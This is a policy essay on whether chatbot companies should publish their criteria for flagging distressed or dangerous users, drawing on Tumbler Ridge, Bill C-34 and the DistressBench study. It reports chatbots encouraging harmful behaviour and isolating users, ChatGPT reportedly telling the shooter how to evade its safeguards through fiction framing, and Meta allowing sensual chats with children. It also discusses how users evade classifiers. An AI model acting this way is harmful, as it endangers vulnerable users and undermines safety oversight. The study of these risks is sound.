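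People who speak more openly will also talk to the chatbot about suicide more often, whether or not the system flags them. Three quarters of participants often found talking to AI helpful, but 54% had seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an unfounded belief. Of the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 had seen at least one of these. If published criteria persuade people like them to confide in a chatbot, its replies may matter more than whether the system flags them.

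## Political pressure on published and unpublished criteria

Politicians, churches, professional bodies and advocacy groups respond to flagging criteria, as users do, and can get them changed. In April 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security sent police forces a short assessment of right-wing extremism. The department wrote in a footnote that the term could include groups devoted to a single issue, such as opposition to abortion or immigration, and warned in the text that extremists might try to recruit returning veterans. It intended the assessment only for law enforcement, but the document leaked within days. Critics read the footnote as calling every opponent of abortion an extremist, and the American Legion protested on behalf of veterans. Janet Napolitano, who ran the department, apologised to veterans, and the department withdrew the assessment.

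A definition often becomes politicised when someone quotes it without its qualifications and a group recognises itself in it. Officials then threaten the body that wrote it, and that body changes or drops the text to end the trouble. This can happen without anyone showing that the definition was wrong. The department, for example, did not base its decision to withdraw its warning on evidence that extremists were leaving veterans alone.

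### Politicisation and legitimate objection

Political pressure can also correct a mistake. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's published manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Gay activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970, and a committee heard their case and reviewed the research. The board removed the diagnosis in December 1973, and 58% of the members who voted in a referendum the next year upheld the decision. Opponents complained that a scientific body had given in to protest. The association had responded to protest, but it also had evidence for the change. In a 1957 study by the psychologist Evelyn Hooker, for example, experts could not tell gay men's psychological test results from those of straight men.

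Evidence alone can't settle some choices, such as where to set the threshold for reporting users to the police. Research might estimate how many more harmless people would be reported for each attack prevented by lowering it, but can't determine how many would be too many. An elected government has at least as good a claim to decide that as a company does.

Canada's parliament is having a fairly ordinary argument over how Bill C-34, a proposed online safety law, should define hate content. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) explains that the bill's definition is "fomenting vilification and detestation", while the Conservatives want the stricter criminal standard of "intense and extreme" hate speech. The government replies that the bill sends nobody to jail and doesn't order platforms to remove hate speech. Critics of the bill answer that the threat of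 large fines will make platforms remove too much anyway. Both sides are arguing about the definition's effects, which is legitimate even though they are also competing for votes.

One way to tell a justified change to the criteria from a concession to political pressure is to ask whether the reason given for the change would still be good if the people demanding it had no power over the organisation.

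### Which criteria are most exposed

Delusion is difficult to define for a classifier because psychiatry's definition depends partly on what a person's community believes. The American diagnostic manual excludes beliefs that a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. A woman who tells a chatbot that God answered her prayer is therefore not deluded, but a classifier that sees only her message has no information about her church. Conspiracy theories are even harder to classify. If a forum with 50,000 members counts as a subculture, the exemption covers whatever its members believe, however dangerous. If it doesn't count, the company has to decide which groups do, and critics can quote any answer it publishes.

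Religious and conservative users can reasonably object that a few companies would decide which beliefs are signs of illness. Governments have abused that power before. Soviet psychiatrists confined dissidents with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included delusions about reforming society. A chatbot becoming more cautious does far less harm than confinement, but the user may never find out why it changed. A company could reduce the problem by relying less on what someone believes and more on what is happening to them, such as several nights without sleep or a sudden conviction that the chatbot has given them a secret mission.

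People who object to criteria for emotional reliance mostly argue that adults should be free to choose their companions. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users protested. Some described the model as a friend or partner. When OpenAI later began moving sensitive conversations to other models, many of the same users felt that it was treating their affection as a symptom. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

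OpenAI's definition requires that the attachment interfere with relationships, well-being or obligations, so affection alone should not count. But someone who is housebound may have few relationships to lose, and the system can't easily detect what the chatbot has displaced. The protesters had a fair point about how the definition would apply to them, but their protest was a poor measure of whether the model was harming anyone, since people who depend on something unhealthily may defend it hardest.

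Muslim groups, civil liberties groups and American conservatives have all objected to extremism criteria that describe what people think instead of what they intend to do. Muslim and civil liberties groups have long argued that counter-extremism programmes treat ordinary piety or anger about foreign policy as warning signs. Conservatives objected on much the same grounds to the US Department of Homeland Security's 2009 assessment of right-wing extremism.

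People who agree that a teenager is in danger can still disagree about whether to tell his parents about his gender identity. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that he wants to die and that he may be transgender. An alert that mentioned gender could reveal this to parents who might throw him out. Other parents would be appalled to learn that a company knew what was troubling their child and kept it from them. OpenAI limits its alerts to the information parents need to support a teenager's safety. Reviewers would have to decide whether that includes gender, and a published rule either way would anger one side.

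### Published criteria under attack

The best-known attack on published health criteria was over a guideline on back pain. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), a US federal body created in 1989, convened panels to write clinical guidelines. In December 1994 a panel of 23 experts, led by an orthopaedic surgeon, published its guideline on acute low back pain. It concluded that most patients recover without surgery, and recommended simple painkillers, staying active and sometimes spinal manipulation. Researchers funded by the agency had also found little evidence for spinal fusion, an expensive operation.

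The North American Spine Society criticised the research methods, and some back surgeons formed a lobbying group that urged Congress to abolish the agency. A manufacturer of the screws used in spinal fusion sued to stop the guideline. In 1995, House Republicans tried to end the agency's funding. The agency survived, but Congress cut its budget by more than a fifth. It stopped writing guidelines in 1996, and in 1999 Congress renamed it, dropping the word "policy".

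Besides the surgeons, the agency faced Republicans who associated it with President Clinton's failed health reforms and were looking for budget cuts. The critics didn't prove the guideline wrong. In 2017, the American College of Physicians was still recommending treatments without drugs, such as heat and massage, as the first choice for acute back pain. Publishing the evidence let other doctors see that the panel had a good case, but it didn't give the agency any allies with as much at stake as the surgeons. Patients who avoid an unnecessary operation don't usually write to Congress, and people helped by a chatbot's flag probably won't either.

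In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chose which posts people saw. Readers quickly found labels that recorded whether the author of a post was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk, the company's owner. An engineer said the labels were for statistics, so that staff could check whether a change to the system favoured one group. Musk said he had not known about the labels and they should not be there, and Twitter deleted them.

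If the engineer was right, the embarrassment didn't change how posts were ranked, but it did remove a way to test the ranking for bias. An AI company could face the same problem. To check whether its delusion classifier wrongly flags evangelical Christians more often than atheists, it would have to label some test conversations by religion. If it published those labels without an explanation, readers could easily conclude that it was targeting Christians.

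In January 2025, Meta made a more consequential change to its published rules, allowing users to call people mentally ill because of their gender identity or sexual orientation. It cited political and religious debate. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, presented the wider set of changes as a return to free expression. Donald Trump, who had threatened to imprison him and was about to become president, said the changes were "probably" a response to his threats. In April, Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced them hastily and outside its normal procedure. Meta keeps earlier versions of its rules online, so the public could see which sentences it had changed, but could not establish how much Trump's threats had influenced the decision.

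### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself.

The criteria at issue in the Tumbler Ridge case were for calling the police about danger to others, but the shooter was also the kind of user that distress flags are meant to find. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes a ruling that says she "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

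In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees had discussed whether to alert Canadian police.

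Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. He and three other ministers wanted a new policy on when the company reports threats. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said afterwards that if changes did not come "very quickly, the government's going to be making changes". O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting and promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, regular checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems, and further work on the referral criteria with the Canadian government.

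The letter also disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened those criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

If that is right, OpenAI had accepted the main criticism of its threshold before any minister made it. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI gave no date for the changes and, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, did not answer repeated questions about when they took effect. A dated list of changes would have settled the question without revealing any of the signals OpenAI uses to flag users.

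The ministers had good reason to be alarmed, but one terrible case is very little help in deciding where a threshold should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users in a year go on to attack someone. A strict rule leads to 1,000 police referrals, including 20 of the attackers. A looser rule leads to 20,000 referrals, including 40 of the attackers. Under the looser rule, police receive reports on 20 more attackers but also on 18,980 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 950 for each additional attacker. A government might accept that, depending on what the police do when they arrive, but it would need the real figures to decide sensibly.

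British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for one national minimum standard. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, was open to legislation but objected to Canadians having to give up civil liberties, particularly free speech, to be safe. Both positions are reasonable, and an open debate in parliament is a better place to settle the disagreement than a private meeting where ministers threaten to legislate.

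Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot operators to publish a safety plan that includes any criteria and processes they use to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Operators would also have to publish the number of notifications and the agencies they notified, but would report the circumstances of each notification only to a new regulator. They could leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the public version. An operator would therefore probably have to publish a threshold stated in words, such as "credible and imminent", but might be able to withhold its classifier's numerical threshold.

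JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls this reporting duty a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the police. This goes some way towards Eby's common standard, though the bill itself sets no threshold. A chatbot would also have to interrupt any conversation in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, and direct the user to a service where a human is available.

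Civil libertarians fear that the duty to publish will change the criteria. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that it will encourage companies to send the police private chats that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The bill requires companies to publish their criteria "if any", so a company could lawfully state that it has none, but few would want to explain that after another shooting. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that the published plans could help plaintiffs bring class actions when a company's measures prove inadequate. Companies might respond by describing their criteria as vaguely as they can.

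The pressure grew in September, when the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar instructions for getting round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. According to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026), British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor, thought existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

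Even British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble seeing OpenAI's rules. The commissioner asked for the company's policies and practices, and for details of its applications' interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but OpenAI did not comply, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. OpenAI went to court to challenge the order.

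OpenAI has become more open about results. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. OpenAI has also tightened its rules for teenagers. Rijo explains that they will no longer get practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

Victims, their families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed, citing among other things the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The logs should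 help outsiders judge how alarming her messages were, but without the criteria that applied in June 2025, they won't be able to tell whether reviewers misapplied the rule or the rule itself was too strict.

Bill C-34 was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which pass.

### Meta's leaked chatbot standards

Meta had even less warning than OpenAI when, in August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

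Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation the next day and demanded earlier drafts and the names of those responsible. Democrats were critical too, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies that month, warning them not to harm children. In September, a Senate subcommittee heard from bereaved parents, including Adam Raine's father. In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

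Politicians could object to a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with a child without taking it out of context, and Meta itself didn't defend the examples, so it would be wrong to call their response politicisation. Because the examples had been secret, politicians could also present them as something Meta had hidden, which would have been harder if the company had published a draft for comment.

### What American law allows a state to demand

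A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

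California argued that it only wanted transparency. The court answered that a company that has to say what it considers racist or extremist is giving an opinion on a controversial subject. The state could therefore require this only if nothing less intrusive would serve its purpose. The judges suggested less intrusive options, such as having a company disclose whether it moderates a category without defining it, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, though companies still have to publish their terms of service. X sued New York over a similar law that June.

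A state that ordered chatbot companies to publish their definitions of delusion, extremism or unhealthy dependence would risk the same result. Duties to publish a suicide protocol, such as California's, look safer because they concern how a product responds to a recognised danger and don't require a company to take a position on a disputed category. The risk would rise if officials read "details on the protocol" as requiring the company to say which beliefs it considers delusional.

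The court's alternatives also work less well for chatbots. A company could list its categories, but it could hardly publish a sample of private conversations about suicide. Confidentiality might not solve the constitutional problem either. A few weeks earlier, in a case brought by the trade association NetChoice, the same court had blocked a California requirement to write assessments of risks to children, even though the assessments were mainly for the state. The First Amendment doesn't apply in Canada or the European Union, so the fullest definitions may appear there first, and Americans could read them too.

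A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, among other ideas, as sources of bias. Companies can show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. Guidance to agencies followed in December.

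The order covers what the government buys, so it doesn't govern how OpenAI flags a teenager who uses ChatGPT at home. But companies often sell agencies versions of the models they offer everyone else. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason not to mention gender identity in a published taxonomy, even if only to warn reviewers not to mistake it for an illness. It might delete the warning without the public knowing why.

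A second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It also called for Congress to override many state laws, but not those that protect children, so state rules on flagging distressed teenagers are politically safer than rules on flagging adults with delusions.

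### Protecting criteria from pressure

An independent panel can keep a company or a minister from writing the criteria alone. AHCPR had such a panel, but the agency's opponents targeted its budget instead. Meta changed its rules in January 2025 without waiting for its Oversight Board's advice. A panel would be better protected if its funding were fixed for several years and the company had to respond publicly to the panel's advice before changing a definition.

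Public comment can bring in people the panel has overlooked, such as clergy who could explain what members of their church mean when they say God spoke to them. But it is also easy to flood with fake comments. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A company should therefore look for new arguments and evidence in the comments and ignore the totals.

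Reasons and version histories take less work, and a company can start keeping them right away. They would be most useful if they also recorded what officials had asked for. Many platforms already publish counts of government requests to remove posts, and an AI company could do the same for requests to change its criteria. O'Leary's letter comes close to such a record, since it sets out what the ministers wanted and what OpenAI agreed to do.

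Records of officials' requests and changes to the criteria could matter in court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a case about federal pressure on social media platforms, largely because the plaintiffs could not trace particular moderation decisions to particular officials. The platforms had also begun restricting some of the posts before the officials contacted them. A dated log would help show whether a request came before a change, although officials could avoid leaving a record by making requests by phone.

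## Publishing some parts and withholding others

A company can publish or withhold most parts of its flagging criteria independently of the others. The table rates each of the seven parts. The ratings are rough judgements, and a company with its own data might change some of them.

| Part | What outsiders could correct | Help to someone evading | Political exposure | Who could see it if the public can't |
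|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | A missing condition, such as eating disorders | Very little | High for delusion, low for suicide | Regulators |
| Definitions | Wording that takes in fiction or ordinary faith | Some | High | Clinicians and regulators |
| Consequences | An alert that puts someone in danger at home | Very little, though it may give them a reason to evade | High where parents or police are involved | At least the flagged user |
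| Worked examples | A case that experts would decide differently | Some, mostly from borderline cases | High, because they are easy to quote | Researchers |
| Signals | A phrase that mostly picks out healthy people | A lot, if the signal is easy to change | High if a signal tracks religion or identity | Researchers and auditors |
| Thresholds | A line set too low for a serious consequence | Little from a score, more from a rule in words | High after a tragedy | Auditors and regulators |
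| Error rates | A false claim that the system works well | Almost none | Moderate, since bad figures make headlines | Auditors |

A numerical threshold is less useful than a rule in words to someone trying to avoid being flagged. A user who learns that a classifier flags messages scoring above 0.7 can't score their own message without the software. If the rule is "a plan with a date", the user can leave out the date.

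Publishing one part can reveal some of another. Anyone with several thousand of a company's worked examples could train a rough copy of its classifier and work out many of the signals. A few dozen examples would reveal much less.

### Ways to disclose part of the criteria

Publishing the full text is the simplest option. A critic can give the policy to a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, run it on a thousand conversations and look for mistakes. But a user can test a single message the same way and reword it until the model stops flagging it. The live system may have other checks, but publishing the full text is still a poor choice for signals that people can easily change.

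Few users will read a long policy, so a company also needs a plain summary. The summary will have to leave out some qualifications, including ones that matter a great deal to a particular reader. The company could test a draft by asking people who have read the summary, and others who have read the full policy, to predict the outcomes of ten borderline cases. If the two groups' predictions differ, the summary needs more work.

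A company could also publish a range instead of an exact threshold, for example by saying that it sends messages for human review at a score somewhere between 50% and 90%. The public might learn very little from such a range. Almost eight times as many of Adam Raine's messages scored above 50% as above 90%, so a company could review far more or far fewer messages without leaving the range. A range also does little to deter users who are willing to take a chance, as the theory of ambiguity predicts.

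Delayed publication is common in drug regulation. The European Medicines Agency's deadline for publishing a drug company's clinical reports is 120 days after its expert committee's opinion (Quigley, *Transparency*, 2023). A chatbot company could release each version of its signals six months after replacing it. This is fairly safe for signals the company has dropped, but not for those it still uses, and a new version would probably keep many of the old signals because the way people write about despair doesn't change every six months. Delays can also grow. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) attributes the agency's failure to meet its original target, 60 days after the final decision on a drug, to limited resources.

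Companies can share some material with outsiders in confidence. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published tests of 77 model variants on simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce compare their consumer apps with the developer interfaces that outsiders usually test. Transluce published a template of its contracts with the three companies, so readers can look for terms that might have restricted it. But a company that dislikes the findings can refuse such access next time.

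An outside reviewer can also disclose that it relied on material readers can't see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group METR used a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

Regulators can demand access, but the public may learn nothing from it. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has challenged the European Commission for presuming that it could withhold a platform's risk assessment during an investigation. The Ombudsman argued that people should be able to see at least part of the assessment, because the platform had to publish a non-confidential version. Governments with no agreed right of access can be refused it. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler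 Ridge shooter’s chat history* that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chats.

The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* is a useful model for a public log of changes because it lists revisions section by section. A chatbot company's log would also have to cover changes that don't affect the wording, such as retraining a classifier, because they can alter who gets flagged. The company could run every version on the same 10,000 test conversations and publish the number of flags. If the number rose from 400 to 600 after a change logged only as "clarified wording", readers would know to ask why.

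### What outsiders can test without the criteria

Outsiders can learn a lot about a chatbot by testing it, even if the company publishes nothing. Rein, Oathout and colleagues did this in *DistressBench* (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Their test, released in October, has 718 simulated conversations in English covering 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, self-injury and psychosis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, with an average of about ten items weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own.

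Twenty-five leading models went through every conversation three times. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each final reply met each item. All three judges were also among the models tested, but a panel of different judges produced almost the same ranking. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted items and the median model 71.4%.

The most widely reported result is that models missed at least one item about directing the user to help in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every item about recognising the crisis. The summary of *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", which overstates the problem. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. Often it had made a generic suggestion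 where the clinicians wanted a particular service or safety step.

The test also exposed a filter that seemed to react to the wrong signal. One model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The researchers found this problem without seeing the filter's criteria, and the developer could presumably fix it without publishing them.

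However, every simulated user was in crisis, so DistressBench can't measure false positives, such as sending a novelist to a helpline. Testers could add harmless conversations, but they would need a lot of them. A system with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag only about one in a thousand. Reliably telling it from a system with 99.8% specificity would take roughly 23,000 conversations with each, and among 800 million users the less specific system would wrongly flag about 800,000 more people. The testers would also be inventing these conversations without knowing how often real users write murder scenes or joke about dying, which only the company knows.

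The researchers also used the models through a developer interface, so they tested the replies but not the system that alerts a parent or friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's method of setting up linked accounts is better for testing the alerts, though it is slow and finds missed alerts more easily than false ones.

Rein and colleagues faced a similar choice about their own criteria. They are releasing half of the conversations, along with their scoring lists, and withholding the other 359 so that developers can't train models on them. The two halves have a similar mix of situations, so critics can examine a fair sample.

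### A rule for alerting a trusted contact

Suppose a company offers a feature like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, in which reviewers can notify a friend the user has chosen. The company has 40 worked examples that it uses to train reviewers. This is one reasonable set of decisions, with the changes that a sceptic of disclosure and an advocate of it might make:

| Part | Decision | Sceptic | Advocate |
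|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Publish, and say whether self-harm without suicidal intent counts | Same | Same |
| Definition | Publish in full | Publish a summary | Also invite comments before each change |
| Consequences | Publish in full | Same | Same |
| Worked examples | Publish 20, chosen at random | Publish four clear ones | Publish all 40 |
| Signals | Publish the obvious ones and show the rest to researchers and an auditor | Withhold them all from the public | Publish all except those that people are known to evade |
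| Thresholds | Publish the reviewers' rule in words and give the classifier's score to an auditor | Publish only "serious safety concern" | Also publish old scores once the company replaces them |
| Error rates | Publish twice a year | Publish once an auditor has checked them | Publish every month, by age and language |

Companies should publish the category of users they flag and the consequences of being flagged, because users are agreeing to both. The definition should say whether self-harm without suicidal intent counts, which OpenAI's pages leave unclear, and how reviewers treat fiction, past attempts and worry about someone else. Explaining how reviewers treat fiction might encourage a suicidal user to pretend to be writing a story, but that excuse is already well known.

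Choosing the worked examples at random stops the company from publishing only the ones that make it look good. Twenty examples should be enough for clinicians to find a pattern they disagree with, but too few for someone to build an accurate copy of the classifier.

The argument for hiding signals is weaker for trusted-contact alerts than for many other flags. OpenAI lets users remove their trusted contact at any time, which is an easier way to avoid an alert than rewording messages. Secrecy matters mainly for someone who keeps the contact but tones down what they write on a bad night. As with psychological tests, the company can publish the obvious signals and withhold subtler ones, such as a gradual change of tone, until it knows whether people would disguise them.

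The reviewers' rule might be "notify the contact if the user appears to intend to act soon". Users who read it would know that a passing thought of death won't lead to a message. The classifier's score would mean nothing to them, but error rates would help them decide whether to use the feature and whom to name as their contact. If one alert in ten is wrong, someone with a very anxious mother might prefer to name a friend.

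The sceptic and the advocate disagree mainly about who would read the signals. The sceptic is thinking of a man who has decided to die and looks up what not to write, and believes missing him would be far worse than sending an unnecessary message to the friends of a few novelists. The advocate doubts that many such people would read a policy, and worries more about a bad signal that wrongly flags people for years because nobody outside the company can see it. If evidence showed that people with suicidal plans rarely reworded their messages after publication, the sceptic should accept more openness about examples and signals, and if it showed that many did, the advocate should accept less.

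Alerts to parents are a harder case because a teenager may never have wanted them. The company therefore has more reason to expect evasion and might reasonably withhold more of its criteria.

### Objections and replies

A company that is allowed to withhold sensitive material will be tempted to call embarrassing material sensitive. Drug companies have asked for more secrecy than they could justify. In the first year of the European Medicines Agency's publication policy, they proposed 454 redactions for commercial confidentiality, and the agency rejected 76% of them, most often because the company had not properly justified the request. In half of the rejected cases, the information was already public. The agency accepted redactions on only 134 of 1.3 million pages.

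The companies may have learned from this. In the first year, 28 of 54 applications included such requests, but Quigley reports only seven of 46 in 2022. The 2022 figures cover only Covid-19 products, so the policy may not explain all of the difference.

The best reply to the objection is to make companies justify each omission to an outside body. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for the risk and audit reports of very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission explains that a platform may remove a passage if publishing it could, for example, harm users or make the service less secure. It must give the Commission and a national regulator specific reasons for each removal, and should leave a visible mark where the text was. The Commission can treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the law. A chatbot company's public record of one omission might read:

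> One signal of suicidal planning is withheld because, in testing, people who knew about it often avoided it. The regulator and two outside clinicians have seen it in full. The next review is on 1 June.

The outside body must be able to read the full criteria and overrule the company. If it receives only the company's reasons for withholding a signal, it can't tell whether the signal is easy to evade or just a bad one.

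Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

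Platforms pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, reports that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The platforms may have improved, or the auditors may have become more lenient. Regulators could apply the lesson from Gujarat to chatbots by choosing the auditor themselves and having a second team of clinicians judge a sample of the same flags.

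Misleading summaries are easier to detect and correct if someone outside the company has the full text. Quigley explains that drug companies running clinical trials in the EU have to upload two versions of each document at the same time, one complete and one for publication. A regulator that received both versions of a chatbot's criteria could compare them and order a correction.

### A staged trial

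A randomised test of a notice could be the first stage of a longer trial, in which a company publishes more of its criteria at each step:

1. For twelve weeks, a random half of the adults in the trial see a notice that explains the consequences of a flag and gives the reviewers' rule in words. The others see the company's existing pages.
2. The company publishes its definitions and half of its worked examples in some countries, chosen at random. People elsewhere will read them too, so the trial will probably underestimate the effect.
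3. If the results are good, the company publishes one or two of the less obvious signals and waits before publishing more.

It would need to compare four outcomes:

- Disclosure of distress is the share of users who mention suicidal thoughts, checked against an anonymous survey.
- Evasion will be easiest to detect if the company keeps some signals secret. If the published signals become rarer while the secret ones stay as common as before, people are probably rewording their messages.
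- False positives require clinicians to judge a sample of flags from each group without knowing which group the user was in.
- Appeals should include both the number of flags users contest and the share they win. A rise in the number may only mean that more people know they can appeal.

The trial would have to be large. If 0.15% of users mention suicidal plans or intent in a given week, detecting a 10% change in that rate would take about 1.1 million people in each group, which a small company couldn't manage alone. The trial couldn't show whether publication saved lives, because detecting a 10% change in deaths over a year would take about 16 million people in each group, even if the company could find out who had died.

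The company should set a stopping rule before the trial starts, and an independent board that includes clinicians and people who have been suicidal should apply it. With 1.1 million users in each group, about 1,650 people a week who hadn't seen the notice would mention suicidal plans or intent. The board could stop the trial if the weekly total among users who had seen it was at least 165 lower. If the notice had no effect, chance would stop a twelve-week trial no more than about one time in 40. If the notice reduced these mentions by 10%, each weekly check would have about an even chance of detecting the drop. The board should also be able to stop the trial over a single case, such as a user coming to serious harm after reading the notice.

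Both groups must keep the helplines and alerts they already have. Under-18s should stay out of the trial until the results for adults are in, and clinicians should read unflagged users' conversations only if those users consent. Members of the comparison group may confide in the chatbot without knowing that a person could read what they write. If the company believes that users have a right to know this, it can't leave them uninformed indefinitely. It could choose at random who sees the notice first and show it to everyone by the end of the twelve weeks.
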